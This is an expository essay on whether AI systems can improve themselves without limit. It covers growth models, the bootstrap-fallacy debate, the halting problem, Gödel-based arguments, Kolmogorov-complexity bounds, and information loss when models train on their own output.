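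The mathematics is standard, and the claims about AI are all in the assumptions. Jafari and colleagues assume that one number can represent capability, that it changes smoothly, and that the same relation holds however high it goes. They also model computing power, data, energy and money, and show that a hard limit on a resource such as electricity can rule out runaway growth. The measure they propose for practical use fits badly with the theorem because it scores a system by how close its errors are to the lowest achievable level. The score stops rising once the errors reach that level, so it could never become infinite.

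The assumption of smoothness matters because AI systems improve in generations, and each generation takes time to design and train, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he proves that capability cannot become infinite by any date unless the time per generation shrinks quickly towards zero. Otherwise only a finite number of generations fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount. If the system with p = 2 improves once a year instead of continuously, its score after ten years is about 613.

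After 15 years, though, it is about 1.6 million. Ord's result removes the infinity but still allows extremely fast growth. He regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to an earlier critic, wrote that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, so the argument does not depend on the infinity.

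Nobody can work out the size of the feedback from definitions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's "unquestionably" because the loop can weaken when ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short. They ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculate that progress would speed up only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and rising.

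The data behind both numbers are weak, but the numbers let people test a claim that Good treated as certain. They also show that the threshold depends on more than the machine. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as a tipping point in the whole research system, which depends on factors such as the delay between making a discovery and using it. The same AI model could therefore be above the threshold in one laboratory and below it in another.

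### Programs that ran out of steam

Many AI researchers dismissed unlimited self-improvement because their own attempts had failed. They called the idea the bootstrap fallacy, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Hall (2007) reviewed their case in *Self-improving AI*. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, but over the next fifty years every program meant to keep learning stalled, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in.

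The sceptics' explanation was that a learning program has to favour some patterns over others, or it would never settle on anything. The more strongly it favours them, the faster it learns in cases where those patterns hold and the worse it does in other cases. Any program that learns fast enough to be useful should therefore be limited in what it can learn.

Hall accepted this record of failure but noted that it showed only that these particular programs were limited, not that every possible program is. A computer with too few basic operations can do only a few kinds of calculation, but one with a certain modest set of them is a universal machine. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. John von Neumann had suspected that there was such a threshold for machines that build other machines. If learning has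 one, fifty years of failures below it are not evidence about what happens above it.

People might also lack the intelligence needed to design something smarter than themselves. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but Hall remarked that they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Humans may be able to build their equal, and that equal may be able to build another, without any of them being able to build anything smarter.

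Hall nevertheless concluded that such a threshold exists, and his main evidence was science. Individual scientists have poor memories, short lives and fixed habits of thought, but the scientific community keeps learning because someone eventually tries an assumption that everyone else had neglected. Hall therefore thought that a community of machines as capable as research scientists would be above the threshold, though a single machine of average human ability might be just below it. He gave evolution as a second possible example of learning without limit, since it should have stopped at single-celled life if every search stalls as the possibilities multiply.

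Both examples show improvement that has lasted a very long time, but neither is a closed system, because scientists do experiments and the environment tests every organism. Hall's examples therefore support open-ended improvement *with* an outside signal, but are not evidence about improvement without one. They don't prove that there is no limit, either. The middle column of the table also rises for ever, and someone watching it for a few hundred steps could not tell it from a column that stops rising.

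Fifty years of failure in automatic programming also proved a poor guide to the next twenty. Hall called it one of the most poorly developed parts of AI and expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. By 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. But Claude learned from text that people wrote, and people still chose its goals, so its success does not refute the sceptics' claim about *unlimited* self-improvement.

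### Compilers and civilisations

In March 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang revived the sceptical case in a New Yorker article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". One of his examples was the compiler, a program that translates the text programmers write into instructions a computer can carry out. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own text.

Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster instructions than the old one. The old compiler translates the new one's text, and the result works correctly but slowly. The programmer then runs this slow version on its own text and gets a fast version of the same compiler. The program has improved itself, but only once. Running the fast version on the text again gives nothing new, because the text and the rules for translating it have not changed. Improvement also soon stops in Yampolskiy's example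 of a program that speeds up its own code.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a point-by-point reply, calls the compiler a good analogy but then discusses a different danger, that a compiler can carry hidden malicious code which nobody can realistically detect. This does not answer Chiang's point. A better answer is that the compiler stops improving because it has no way to generate new rules and no criterion for selecting among them. Ashby's chess machine had both. A program that proposes changes to its own rules, tests them and keeps the ones that work need not stop after one round. It may still stop later, when it runs out of good proposals or when its test can no longer distinguish better from worse.

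Chiang also doubted that being very intelligent tells anyone how to make others more so. A person with an IQ of 300 might not be able to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. One reply is that the increase could come in smaller steps. Going from 300 to 301 sounds manageable, and fifty such steps would reach 350, but only if the steps stay the same size. If the first step gains one point and each later step gains half as much as the one before, nobody ever reaches 302.

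The reply is stronger on computing power. Chiang compared a sped-up AI to an average programmer locked in a room for a century with a single task. Nobody can give that programmer a second brain, but a laboratory can give an AI system more chips. Recent systems have improved a great deal in this way without anyone fully understanding them. However, someone outside the room still has to make the chips.

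Chiang's most interesting objection was that civilisations, rather than individuals, improve themselves. People today can do far more than people 2,000 years ago, mostly because they inherit tools, writing and other people's discoveries. No single genius built that inheritance, so there is little reason to expect a single machine to build the equivalent alone. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that accepts most of his case, says only that computers will not make themselves smarter if left to work alone. That qualified claim does not cover a laboratory's AI systems, which use the internet, run experiments and work with people.

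Hall also had an answer for the isolated machine in a later essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*. He left open whether individual scientists get better at their work, but thought their shared knowledge clearly keeps improving. He then imagined 100,000 connected machines, each equal to a very able person and running 100 times as fast. Together they would do ten million years of one person's thinking every year. If a civilisation can improve itself, this artificial one should too, although Hall believed it would never understand anything people could not have understood given enough centuries.

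Faster thinking would not speed up everything a civilisation does, however. The machines could think about a new drug 100 times as fast as people, but patients would take just as long to recover. If the machines skipped clinical trials and relied on what they already knew, they would be a closed system, and the history of human civilisation has no example of a closed system making progress.

None of the critics derives a contradiction from the idea of a machine smarter than its maker. They object to the later steps, which the argument supports only with the proportionality thesis, a claim about how the world works. Logically, each machine in a line could be smarter than its maker whether intelligence has a ceiling at 120 or no ceiling. Argument alone can therefore show that a machine could in principle exceed its maker, but not that the process will continue.

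## What no computer can compute, however it is reprogrammed

Only measurement can settle how fast the gains shrink from one machine to the next, and new evidence can change the answer. But mathematicians have proved that computers also have limits that no new program or faster chip can overcome. The best known is the halting problem.

### Why no program can solve the halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Imagine a checker that takes the text of any program and its input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs for ever". A short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The checker would determine whether this program ever stops and so, without any number theory, answer the question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742.

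Suppose that somebody has written this checker. A programmer can then build it into a second program, called Contrary, which works in three steps:

1. Contrary takes in the text of some program.
2. It runs the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input.
3. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.

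Contrary is also a text, so the programmer can run it with its own text as the input. If the checker outputs "stops" for this case, Contrary runs for ever, and if it outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops, so the checker is wrong either way. The argument does not depend on how the checker works, so it rules out every possible checker, including those that a future machine might design.

The programmer could patch the checker with a special rule for Contrary, but that would fix only the one case. Every patched checker is a new program, and it fails in the same way on a new Contrary built from it.

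Despite the proof, a checker can still be right about a great many programs. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a limited number of states. If a real computer runs without new input for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A larger computer could therefore, in principle, determine whether a program ever stops by counting its steps. But Turing estimated that the Manchester computer of his day had about 10 to the power 50,000 states, so the count could not be finished in a human lifetime.

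Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) questions that attribution. Turing's own example in 1950 was the closely related problem of whether a given machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question.

### What self-rewriting leaves unchanged

Universal machines can all imitate one another, so they all fail at the same problems, however much time and memory they have. A program that rewrites itself has the same limits, however many times it does so. Each rewrite is a step that a computer carries out, and an interpreter whose own code never changes can carry out the same steps on a copy of the program. If the self-rewriting program eventually solved the halting problem, the interpreter and the copy would together be a fixed program that solves it, and no such program exists.

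*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) turns this reasoning into theorems about AI agents. Lu first specifies everything the system can consult for answers, such as a database or a teacher. The system may then make any number of revisions to its solver, to the evaluator that judges new solvers, and to the improver that proposes them. Lu proves that if the whole process answers every case of a yes-or-no task correctly, some program with access to the same resources could have done so from the start.

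A new outside source of answers enlarges the class of problems a computer can solve only if no program could have worked out those answers from the resources the computer already had. Even then, the class grows at most to what the old and new resources can do together. A language model running on an ordinary computer does not enlarge the class, because its answers come from a computation, though consulting it may save years of work.

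Training on a finite amount of data cannot enlarge the class either, because a programmer could in principle type all the data into the program as a long list, and the result would still be an ordinary program. This applies even to all the text that people have ever written.

Lu states that these theorems place "no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". In one of the paper's examples, a program works out answers slowly and stores them in a table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows without end, although its class never changes.

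Yampolskiy's survey includes an attempted proof that a program cannot rewrite itself to solve a problem it could not solve before. Yampolskiy reasons that if the rewritten program can solve the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. This works if "can solve" means "can solve eventually, after any amount of rewriting". If it means "can solve within a week", there is no contradiction, because the original program may need a month to rewrite itself, while the rewritten program needs only a day to solve the problem.

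Outside information can also be necessary without enlarging the class. In one of Lu's examples, a teacher has a secret rule about numbers in binary. The rule picks some of the last three digits, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the picked digits are 1. There are eight such rules, all easy to compute, but computing alone cannot reveal which one the teacher has chosen. Asking about the numbers 1, 2 and 4 settles the answer for every number. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 is not enough, because the rules "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" and "the third digit from the end is 1" give the same answers for those three numbers but different answers for 1.

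Lu also tested whether a program gains by revising its own choice of questions. In a version with 12 digits, some inputs came up much more often than others, and halfway through, Lu changed which inputs were common. After the change, the self-revising program could guarantee its answers for about 50% of the inputs, averaged over the period before it had asked all its questions, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old list of questions. Self-revision therefore produced a large gain inside a fixed class. But a simple standard method reached 53% with far less computing, so an ordinary programmer could have done better in this case.

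A program that can revise its answers can appear to solve the halting problem. It starts with the guess that another program "runs for ever", runs that program step by step, and changes the guess to "stops" if the program stops. For every program, the guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But while the guess is still "runs for ever", there is no general method for telling whether it is final, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

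### Whether people are above the limit

The halting problem distinguishes machines from their makers only if people can do what machines cannot. The main argument that they can is based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, which is true because it states exactly that.

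In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) used this theorem to argue that a mind cannot be a machine. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so there is a sentence it can never produce, although a person can see that the sentence is true. An engineer can add the missing sentence, but, as with the patched checkers, that makes a different machine with a new missing sentence. Even a rule that adds an endless series of such sentences leaves one out. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, later agreed that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines more directly, but said that Gödel's gave him something more.

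Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. Someone who finds a question that one machine answers wrongly has outdone only that machine. Another machine may get the answer right, and nobody can outdo all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to, because anyone who believes the mind is a machine must say which machine, and he could then find a question it could not answer correctly.

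Lucas also conceded that machines are undoubtedly superior to minds in some respects, and that the question they cannot answer is a rather trivial one. He claimed only that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better. So even if his argument works, a machine could be smarter than its maker without being better at every task.

Cheng (2019) reports in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that most logicians think the argument fails, although they disagree about why. Lucas can prove that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but a common objection is that the machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is usually taken to mean that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and Cheng notes that no procedure can tell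 in general which machines are consistent. If Lucas is himself a machine, he seems no more able than any other machine to prove his own consistency.

Lucas answered that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the relevant sense, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. But they may not notice for a long time. Lucas himself mentioned early set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts another case, a proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879 and nobody refuted until 1890.

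The encyclopedia also describes a reply by C. H. Whiteley, who proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so without contradiction. If such a sentence shows that a machine is inferior to a person, it also shows that Lucas is inferior to everyone else. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that people may be machines too complicated to describe themselves, in which case they could never write down their own Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true.

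In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove by contradiction that no formal system captures all of a person's mathematical reasoning. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of mine. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. It remains sound if I add the statement "I am F", so I know that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, which contradicts the assumption that it captures all my reasoning.

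Chalmers put the weak point in the second step, arguing that believing that one knows oneself to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction does not count against F. Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty for programs that have to trust their own reasoning. Penrose's stated conclusion, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes it, is only that mathematicians do not rely on a *knowably* sound method. They could still be following a sound method without being able to know that it is sound.

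Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges the premise that a machine cannot establish its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem concerns a single sentence about all numbers, roughly "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction". Artemov replaces it with an endless series of sentences, one for each number. He gives a method for proving each one within ordinary arithmetic, and proves, also within arithmetic, that the method never fails. He argues that arithmetic thereby proves its own consistency, and that this demolishes the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. The second claim seems too strong, because Artemov accepts that Gödel's single sentence remains unprovable, which leaves the gap that Lucas pointed to. But his proof weakens the idea that only a mind could have good grounds for thinking itself consistent.

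Perhaps the simplest way for a machine to avoid the limit set by Gödel's theorem is to make mistakes, as people do, because the theorem applies only to consistent systems. Turing suggested dropping the requirement of consistency. Lucas objected that the theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) supports him with a version of the theorem for reasoners that may retract statements but eventually settle on which to keep. But people also correct themselves, so if they are computable, the result applies to them too, and human reason also has an absolute limit.

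In 1951 Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. If the second is true because human minds are computable, then maker and machine share the same limits, and the halting problem gives neither an advantage.

Some computer scientists still suspect that human intelligence is not computable. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis rank machines by their power to learn and observe that none had reached the levels of independent creativity or general intelligence. They suggest that human intelligence depends on bodies and communities, and so may be beyond any computation. But their evidence was what machines had failed to do by 2019, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Denning and Lewis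 also do not identify a task that people can do and no program could.

### The limits that bind sooner

Two computers in the same class can differ enormously in what they achieve. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. It could perhaps work out everything about human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. People and machines also have limited time and memory, which restrict what they can achieve long before the halting problem does.

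In chess, search time grows quickly with the number of moves a computer looks ahead. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead, counting each side's moves separately, multiplies the number of positions by about 35, and looking two moves further multiplies it by about 1,225. A computer 1,000 times faster therefore sees only about 1.9 moves further by plain search.

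Once a program has found one reply strong enough to show that a move is bad, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it always happens to examine the best move first, this pruning reduces the number of positions it must examine to roughly twice the square root of the number in a full search.

| Moves ahead | Positions in a plain search | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
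| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

With ideal pruning, the computer that is 1,000 times faster sees about 3.9 moves further instead of 1.9. At eight moves ahead, ideal pruning alone speeds up the search as much as a computer 750,000 times faster would. Real programs get only part of this saving, because to get all of it they would have to know the best move before searching. Even so, the example counts against Yampolskiy's view that, for certain hard problems, better solutions will come only from more hardware, not more intelligence. Pruned search still grows explosively, but someone who thinks of pruning can search much further ahead on the same machine.

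The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, used running time to argue against runaway self-improvement. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2. That machine does twice as much design work as the team in the same time, which is enough to build a successor of intelligence about 2.8. The next reaches about 3.4, and the series approaches 4 without reaching it, much as in the halving case Chalmers discussed. Gwern objects that Naam holds computing power fixed, while a capable system could get more of it. The limit also disappears if each generation may take longer than the last.

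Nobody knows how hard many important problems are. The best-known open question is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Filling in a sudoku, for example, can take an hour, while checking a finished one takes moments. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, though the question was still open in late November 2026, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*. A "no" would not give people an advantage over machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says the limit might well apply to brains too, and that a machine needs only better rules of thumb than people have, not perfect ones.

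Rules of thumb can give very good answers. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. Gwern notes that by 2007 researchers had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

AI systems have recently moved some of these limits and confirmed others. One task, called 3-SAT, is to find yes-or-no settings that satisfy a long list of simple conditions. Researchers had widely assumed that the work in the hardest cases must multiply by some fixed factor with every added setting. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* describes an AI result that gives a method whose work grows much more slowly. The proof-checking program Lean has checked the result step by step, and Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the assumption in 1999, are leading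 a review of it with Ryan Williams. A better idea can therefore overturn a limit that people had assumed but not proved.

Reprogramming cannot get a computer past a proved limit. In November 2026 OpenAI settled how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers must grow, a question open since 1969, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The work grows as the table's width to the power 2.25, compared with 3 for the schoolbook method. For a table 10,000 numbers wide, that could mean a thousandfold saving, depending on how well the method runs on real chips. Neural networks spend most of their time on this kind of multiplication. An AI system that kept redesigning its own arithmetic could approach that growth rate, but neither it nor any successor could beat it.

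Other problems have no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program that solves them can be replaced by another that is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs, and so on without end. For such a problem, an improver would always have a faster program left to find. But Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and in general no program can take a solution and produce the faster one.

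The stored-program design also limits speed, because the processor has to fetch instructions and data from memory before using them. Suppose that a language model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and that its hardware can fetch 5 trillion bytes and do a thousand trillion operations every second. To produce one fragment of text for one user, the hardware fetches every weight, which takes a fiftieth of a second. The processor does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, which takes only a five-thousandth of a second in total, so it is idle about 99% of the time.

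Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. They can partly avoid it by serving a hundred users with each fetch, but that does not speed up a single chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. They can also store each weight in fewer bits or put the memory closer to the processor. The bottleneck comes from the way people build computers, not from computation itself, so a machine that designed better hardware could reduce it.

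There is a lower limit on the energy computing uses. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 billion-trillionths of a joule of heat at room temperature. A current AI chip uses very roughly a hundred million times that much energy for one arithmetic operation. Each operation erases many bits, so the gap per bit is smaller, but the limit still leaves room for chips to become much more efficient.

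Yampolskiy lists physical limits on computation derived by Hans-Joachim Bremermann, Jacob Bekenstein, Seth Lloyd and others. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, if all its energy goes into computing. A current AI chip performs about 10^15 or 10^16. If speeds doubled every two years, chips would take more than two centuries to reach Lloyd's limit.

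## Theorems on whether a closed program can gain information

The halting problem limits what a computer can work out, and physics limits how quickly. The amount of information in a program might be another limit. If a smarter machine had to hold more information than its maker, a closed system could never produce one, because it receives no new information. Mathematicians measure information in two main ways, by the length of a description and by how much one thing reveals about another, and there is a theorem about closed systems for each.

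### How complex a successor can be

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters can print them. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes the complexity of any text by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter for the other language.

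Programs are texts too, so they also have a complexity. Suppose that a program p, running without any input, outputs the text of another program q. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where K stands for complexity and c is a constant that is the same for every p and q. The proof is short:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs the text of p. Its length is K(p).
2. Put a fixed instruction in front of it: "run what follows to get a text, then run that text as a program".
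3. The combined program produces p and then runs it, which outputs q. Its length is K(p) + c, where c is the length of the instruction, and the shortest program for q cannot be longer than that.

A machine can output a machine of greater complexity, though people often shorten this result to the claim that it cannot. In June 2008 Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample to that claim on SL4, an internet mailing list about advanced AI. His program outputs a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. The line of copies never ends, and no two are the same. Only a finite number of programs are as simple as the first one, so some copy must be more complex than it. The earliest such copy is more complex than the program that output it. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), accepted the example and gave the correct bound, which also covers programs that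 read data. The complexity of the output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a constant.

De Blanc's loophole is very small. Although each step can add as much as the constant c, a million steps cannot add a million times c, because a description of the millionth copy does not have to list the steps. It needs only the first program, the number of steps, and an instruction to keep running each program to get the next. Writing down a number n takes about log₂ n bits, so the millionth successor needs only about 20 extra bits (2 to the power 20 is just over a million), plus a fixed overhead. Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, proved a bound of this kind for self-improving programs. According to Yampolskiy, the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than a constant times log n, which he takes to mean that such a program could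 gain very little knowledge.

### Whether a smarter program must be more complex

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, had already listed the bound among the arguments against recursive self-improvement. He wanted a model in which programs improve without outside information and without a test that somebody else has chosen. Anton Troynikov turned the bound into a full argument on Twitter in 2023, which *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. In outline, it runs:

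1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly.
2. A program that predicts more of the world has to express more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
3. A program that improved itself would therefore have to output a more complex program.
4. No program can do that.

The last step is accurate enough, since 20 bits in a million generations make no practical difference. The mistake is in the second step, as a comparison of two chess programs shows. One searches every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move. It needs only the rules and a simple search procedure, which fit into about 4,000 bytes, or 32,000 bits. The other is a table with one randomly chosen legal move for each of a million positions. If each position has about 35 legal moves, each entry takes 5.1 bits, and because the choices are random, the table can't be compressed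 much below 5 million bits.

The table is about 160 times as complex as the search program but plays terribly, while the search program plays perfectly given enough time. The bound would even allow a program containing the table to replace itself with the search program, which would greatly improve its play while making it much less complex.

The reply to Troynikov explains why this is common. A simple rule can specify an ideal reasoner, but a bad reasoner makes specific mistakes in specific cases, and a full description of it has to include them all. A commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores a hundred measured points and joins them with straight lines can be longer than one that uses the equation of the curve, and it predicts the path less accurately.

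Troynikov may have meant only the shortest program that reaches a given accuracy, as another commenter suggests. Any more accurate program must be at least as long, because a shorter one would itself have been the shortest program to reach that accuracy. For such a program, the argument rules out every improvement in accuracy that needs much more complexity. But nobody starts with the shortest possible program. Programmers write more code than they need, and training sets billions of weights to whatever values reduce the error.

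Complexity also doesn't measure speed or scale. A billion identical computers take only about 30 more bits to describe than one, but they can do a billion times as much work. McCabe used a similar example to argue that complexity is not what anyone cares about in an AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the same diagnosis in 2008, in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The winner may be far more capable than its ancestors, yet it is hardly more complex than the program that produced it. Randomly changing its genes would be the fastest way to raise its complexity, but would probably kill it. Similarly, the Geiger counter in Ashby's chess machine would add a great deal of complexity, although Bigelow was right that it supplied no knowledge of chess.

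Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilisation spanning galaxies. All that civilisation's mathematics would follow from 400 bits. The programmer would be a much worse mathematician than the civilisation but far more complex than the program, because it takes many more than 400 bits to single out one human brain. Nobody knows whether such a short program exists, and nobody could build a computer large enough to run it. The example shows only that the theorem does not rule out a closed system far smarter than its maker.

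Mahoney had trouble defining what the theorem was supposed to rule out. In a September 2008 message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he conceded that his formal definition did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that does better with more running time. He wanted "self-improvement" to mean improvement that uses no information beyond what was available at the start. But this excluded machine learning, schooling and evolution, which are most of the known ways that anything has become smarter.

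### Where complexity does matter

Part of Troynikov's second step is true. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program must be highly complex to predict *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* cites this result in support of Troynikov.

The reasoning resembles the proof about the halting problem. A short addition can turn any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s into a generator. The generator runs the predictor, outputs the opposite digit, and repeats. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, yet the sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that learns to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must have a complexity of nearly a million bits.

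Combined with the bound on successors, this permanently limits what a closed program can predict. If the program starts with a complexity of a million bits, even its millionth successor cannot learn to predict all sequences much more complex than that. But the proof identifies only one such sequence that the predictor must miss, constructed to make its predictions wrong, so a closed program could still become better at predicting the sequences people care about.

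A program can also be highly complex without being capable, as the table of bad moves shows. Yudkowsky makes this point about a similar bound for the halting problem. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine with 500 internal states that can decide whether each machine with nearly 500 states stops, but he would be astonished to find one that could do this for every machine with 50.

A program that takes in data can exceed the limit, because the input also contributes complexity. Mahoney estimated that people inherit about 10 million bits of genetic information and that a human brain can learn about a billion bits. If both figures are right, an adult can know about a hundred times as much as the genes could have specified, and the difference has to come from outside.

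### What copying does to knowledge of the world

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish knowledge from noise. Mutual information does, because it measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin in another room. A model that knows how it landed has one bit of information about the toss, and a model that guesses at random has none. A model that is right 90% of the time has only 0.53 bits, not 0.9, because nobody can tell which of its answers are wrong. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits.

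Suppose a second model learns to copy the first one's answers but miscopies 10% of them. It is right when neither step goes wrong or when both do, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, leaving it with 0.32 bits. If each later model copies the one before with the same error rate, the knowledge soon disappears.

| Model | Right answers | Information about the coin, in bits |
|---|---|---|
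| First | 90% | 0.53 |
| Second | 82% | 0.32 |
| Third | 76% | 0.20 |
| Fifth | 66% | 0.08 |
| Tenth | 55% | 0.01 |

The general rule, called the data-processing inequality, is that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about the world. Let X be a fact about the world, D some data, and Z anything that a process makes from D without other access to X. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D), where I is mutual information.

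Li, Sun and Deng (2026) give a short proof in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. They add up the information about X in D and Z together, in two orders. Starting with D, the total is I(X;D), because Z came from D alone and adds nothing. Starting with Z, the total is I(X;Z) plus whatever D adds, which cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot be more than I(X;D). In the coin example the total is 0.53 bits, of which the second model supplies 0.32 and the first adds the other 0.21.

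The same limit applies to any way of processing the first model's answers, not just copying. A brilliant machine could analyze them for a thousand years and still have no more information about how the coin landed than they contain. Adding random numbers does not help, because they are unrelated to the coin.

### Loops that train on their own output

The inequality applies directly when a language model is trained only on text generated by its predecessor. Li and colleagues show that each model then contains at most as much information about the world as the one before it. In practice, some of that information is lost to errors.

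Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that such a loop has no reason to improve even if nothing goes wrong. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to different texts, and R those of the new one. If the new model trains on an unlimited supply of the old model's text, its average error is

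H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is, and the new model cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy of the old model, including its faults.

With a limited supply of text, the loop also loses variety, which Zenil and colleagues measure as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the one before, variety falls on average by a fraction 1/N of its current value each generation. For example, if a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and each generation uses 100 samples, variety starts at 50% and falls to about 18% on average after 100 generations. Eventually only one of the two answers survives, and which one is a matter of chance. This is one mechanism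 behind model collapse, the decline of models that train on their own output. The calculation describes repeated sampling, not neural networks in general.

Li and colleagues saw a similar drift in a model that judged whether other models' answers met certain requirements. In one version, the model had to infer the requirements itself and was trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer of the same answers after each round of training, until it rejected nearly all of them.

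A loop of this kind can still improve for a while. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one for 15 rounds on a small language model. One part of the system wrote mathematics problems, and another answered each one several times. The system treated the most common answer as correct, whether or not it was. Accuracy on separate test problems rose until the fourth round and later fell.

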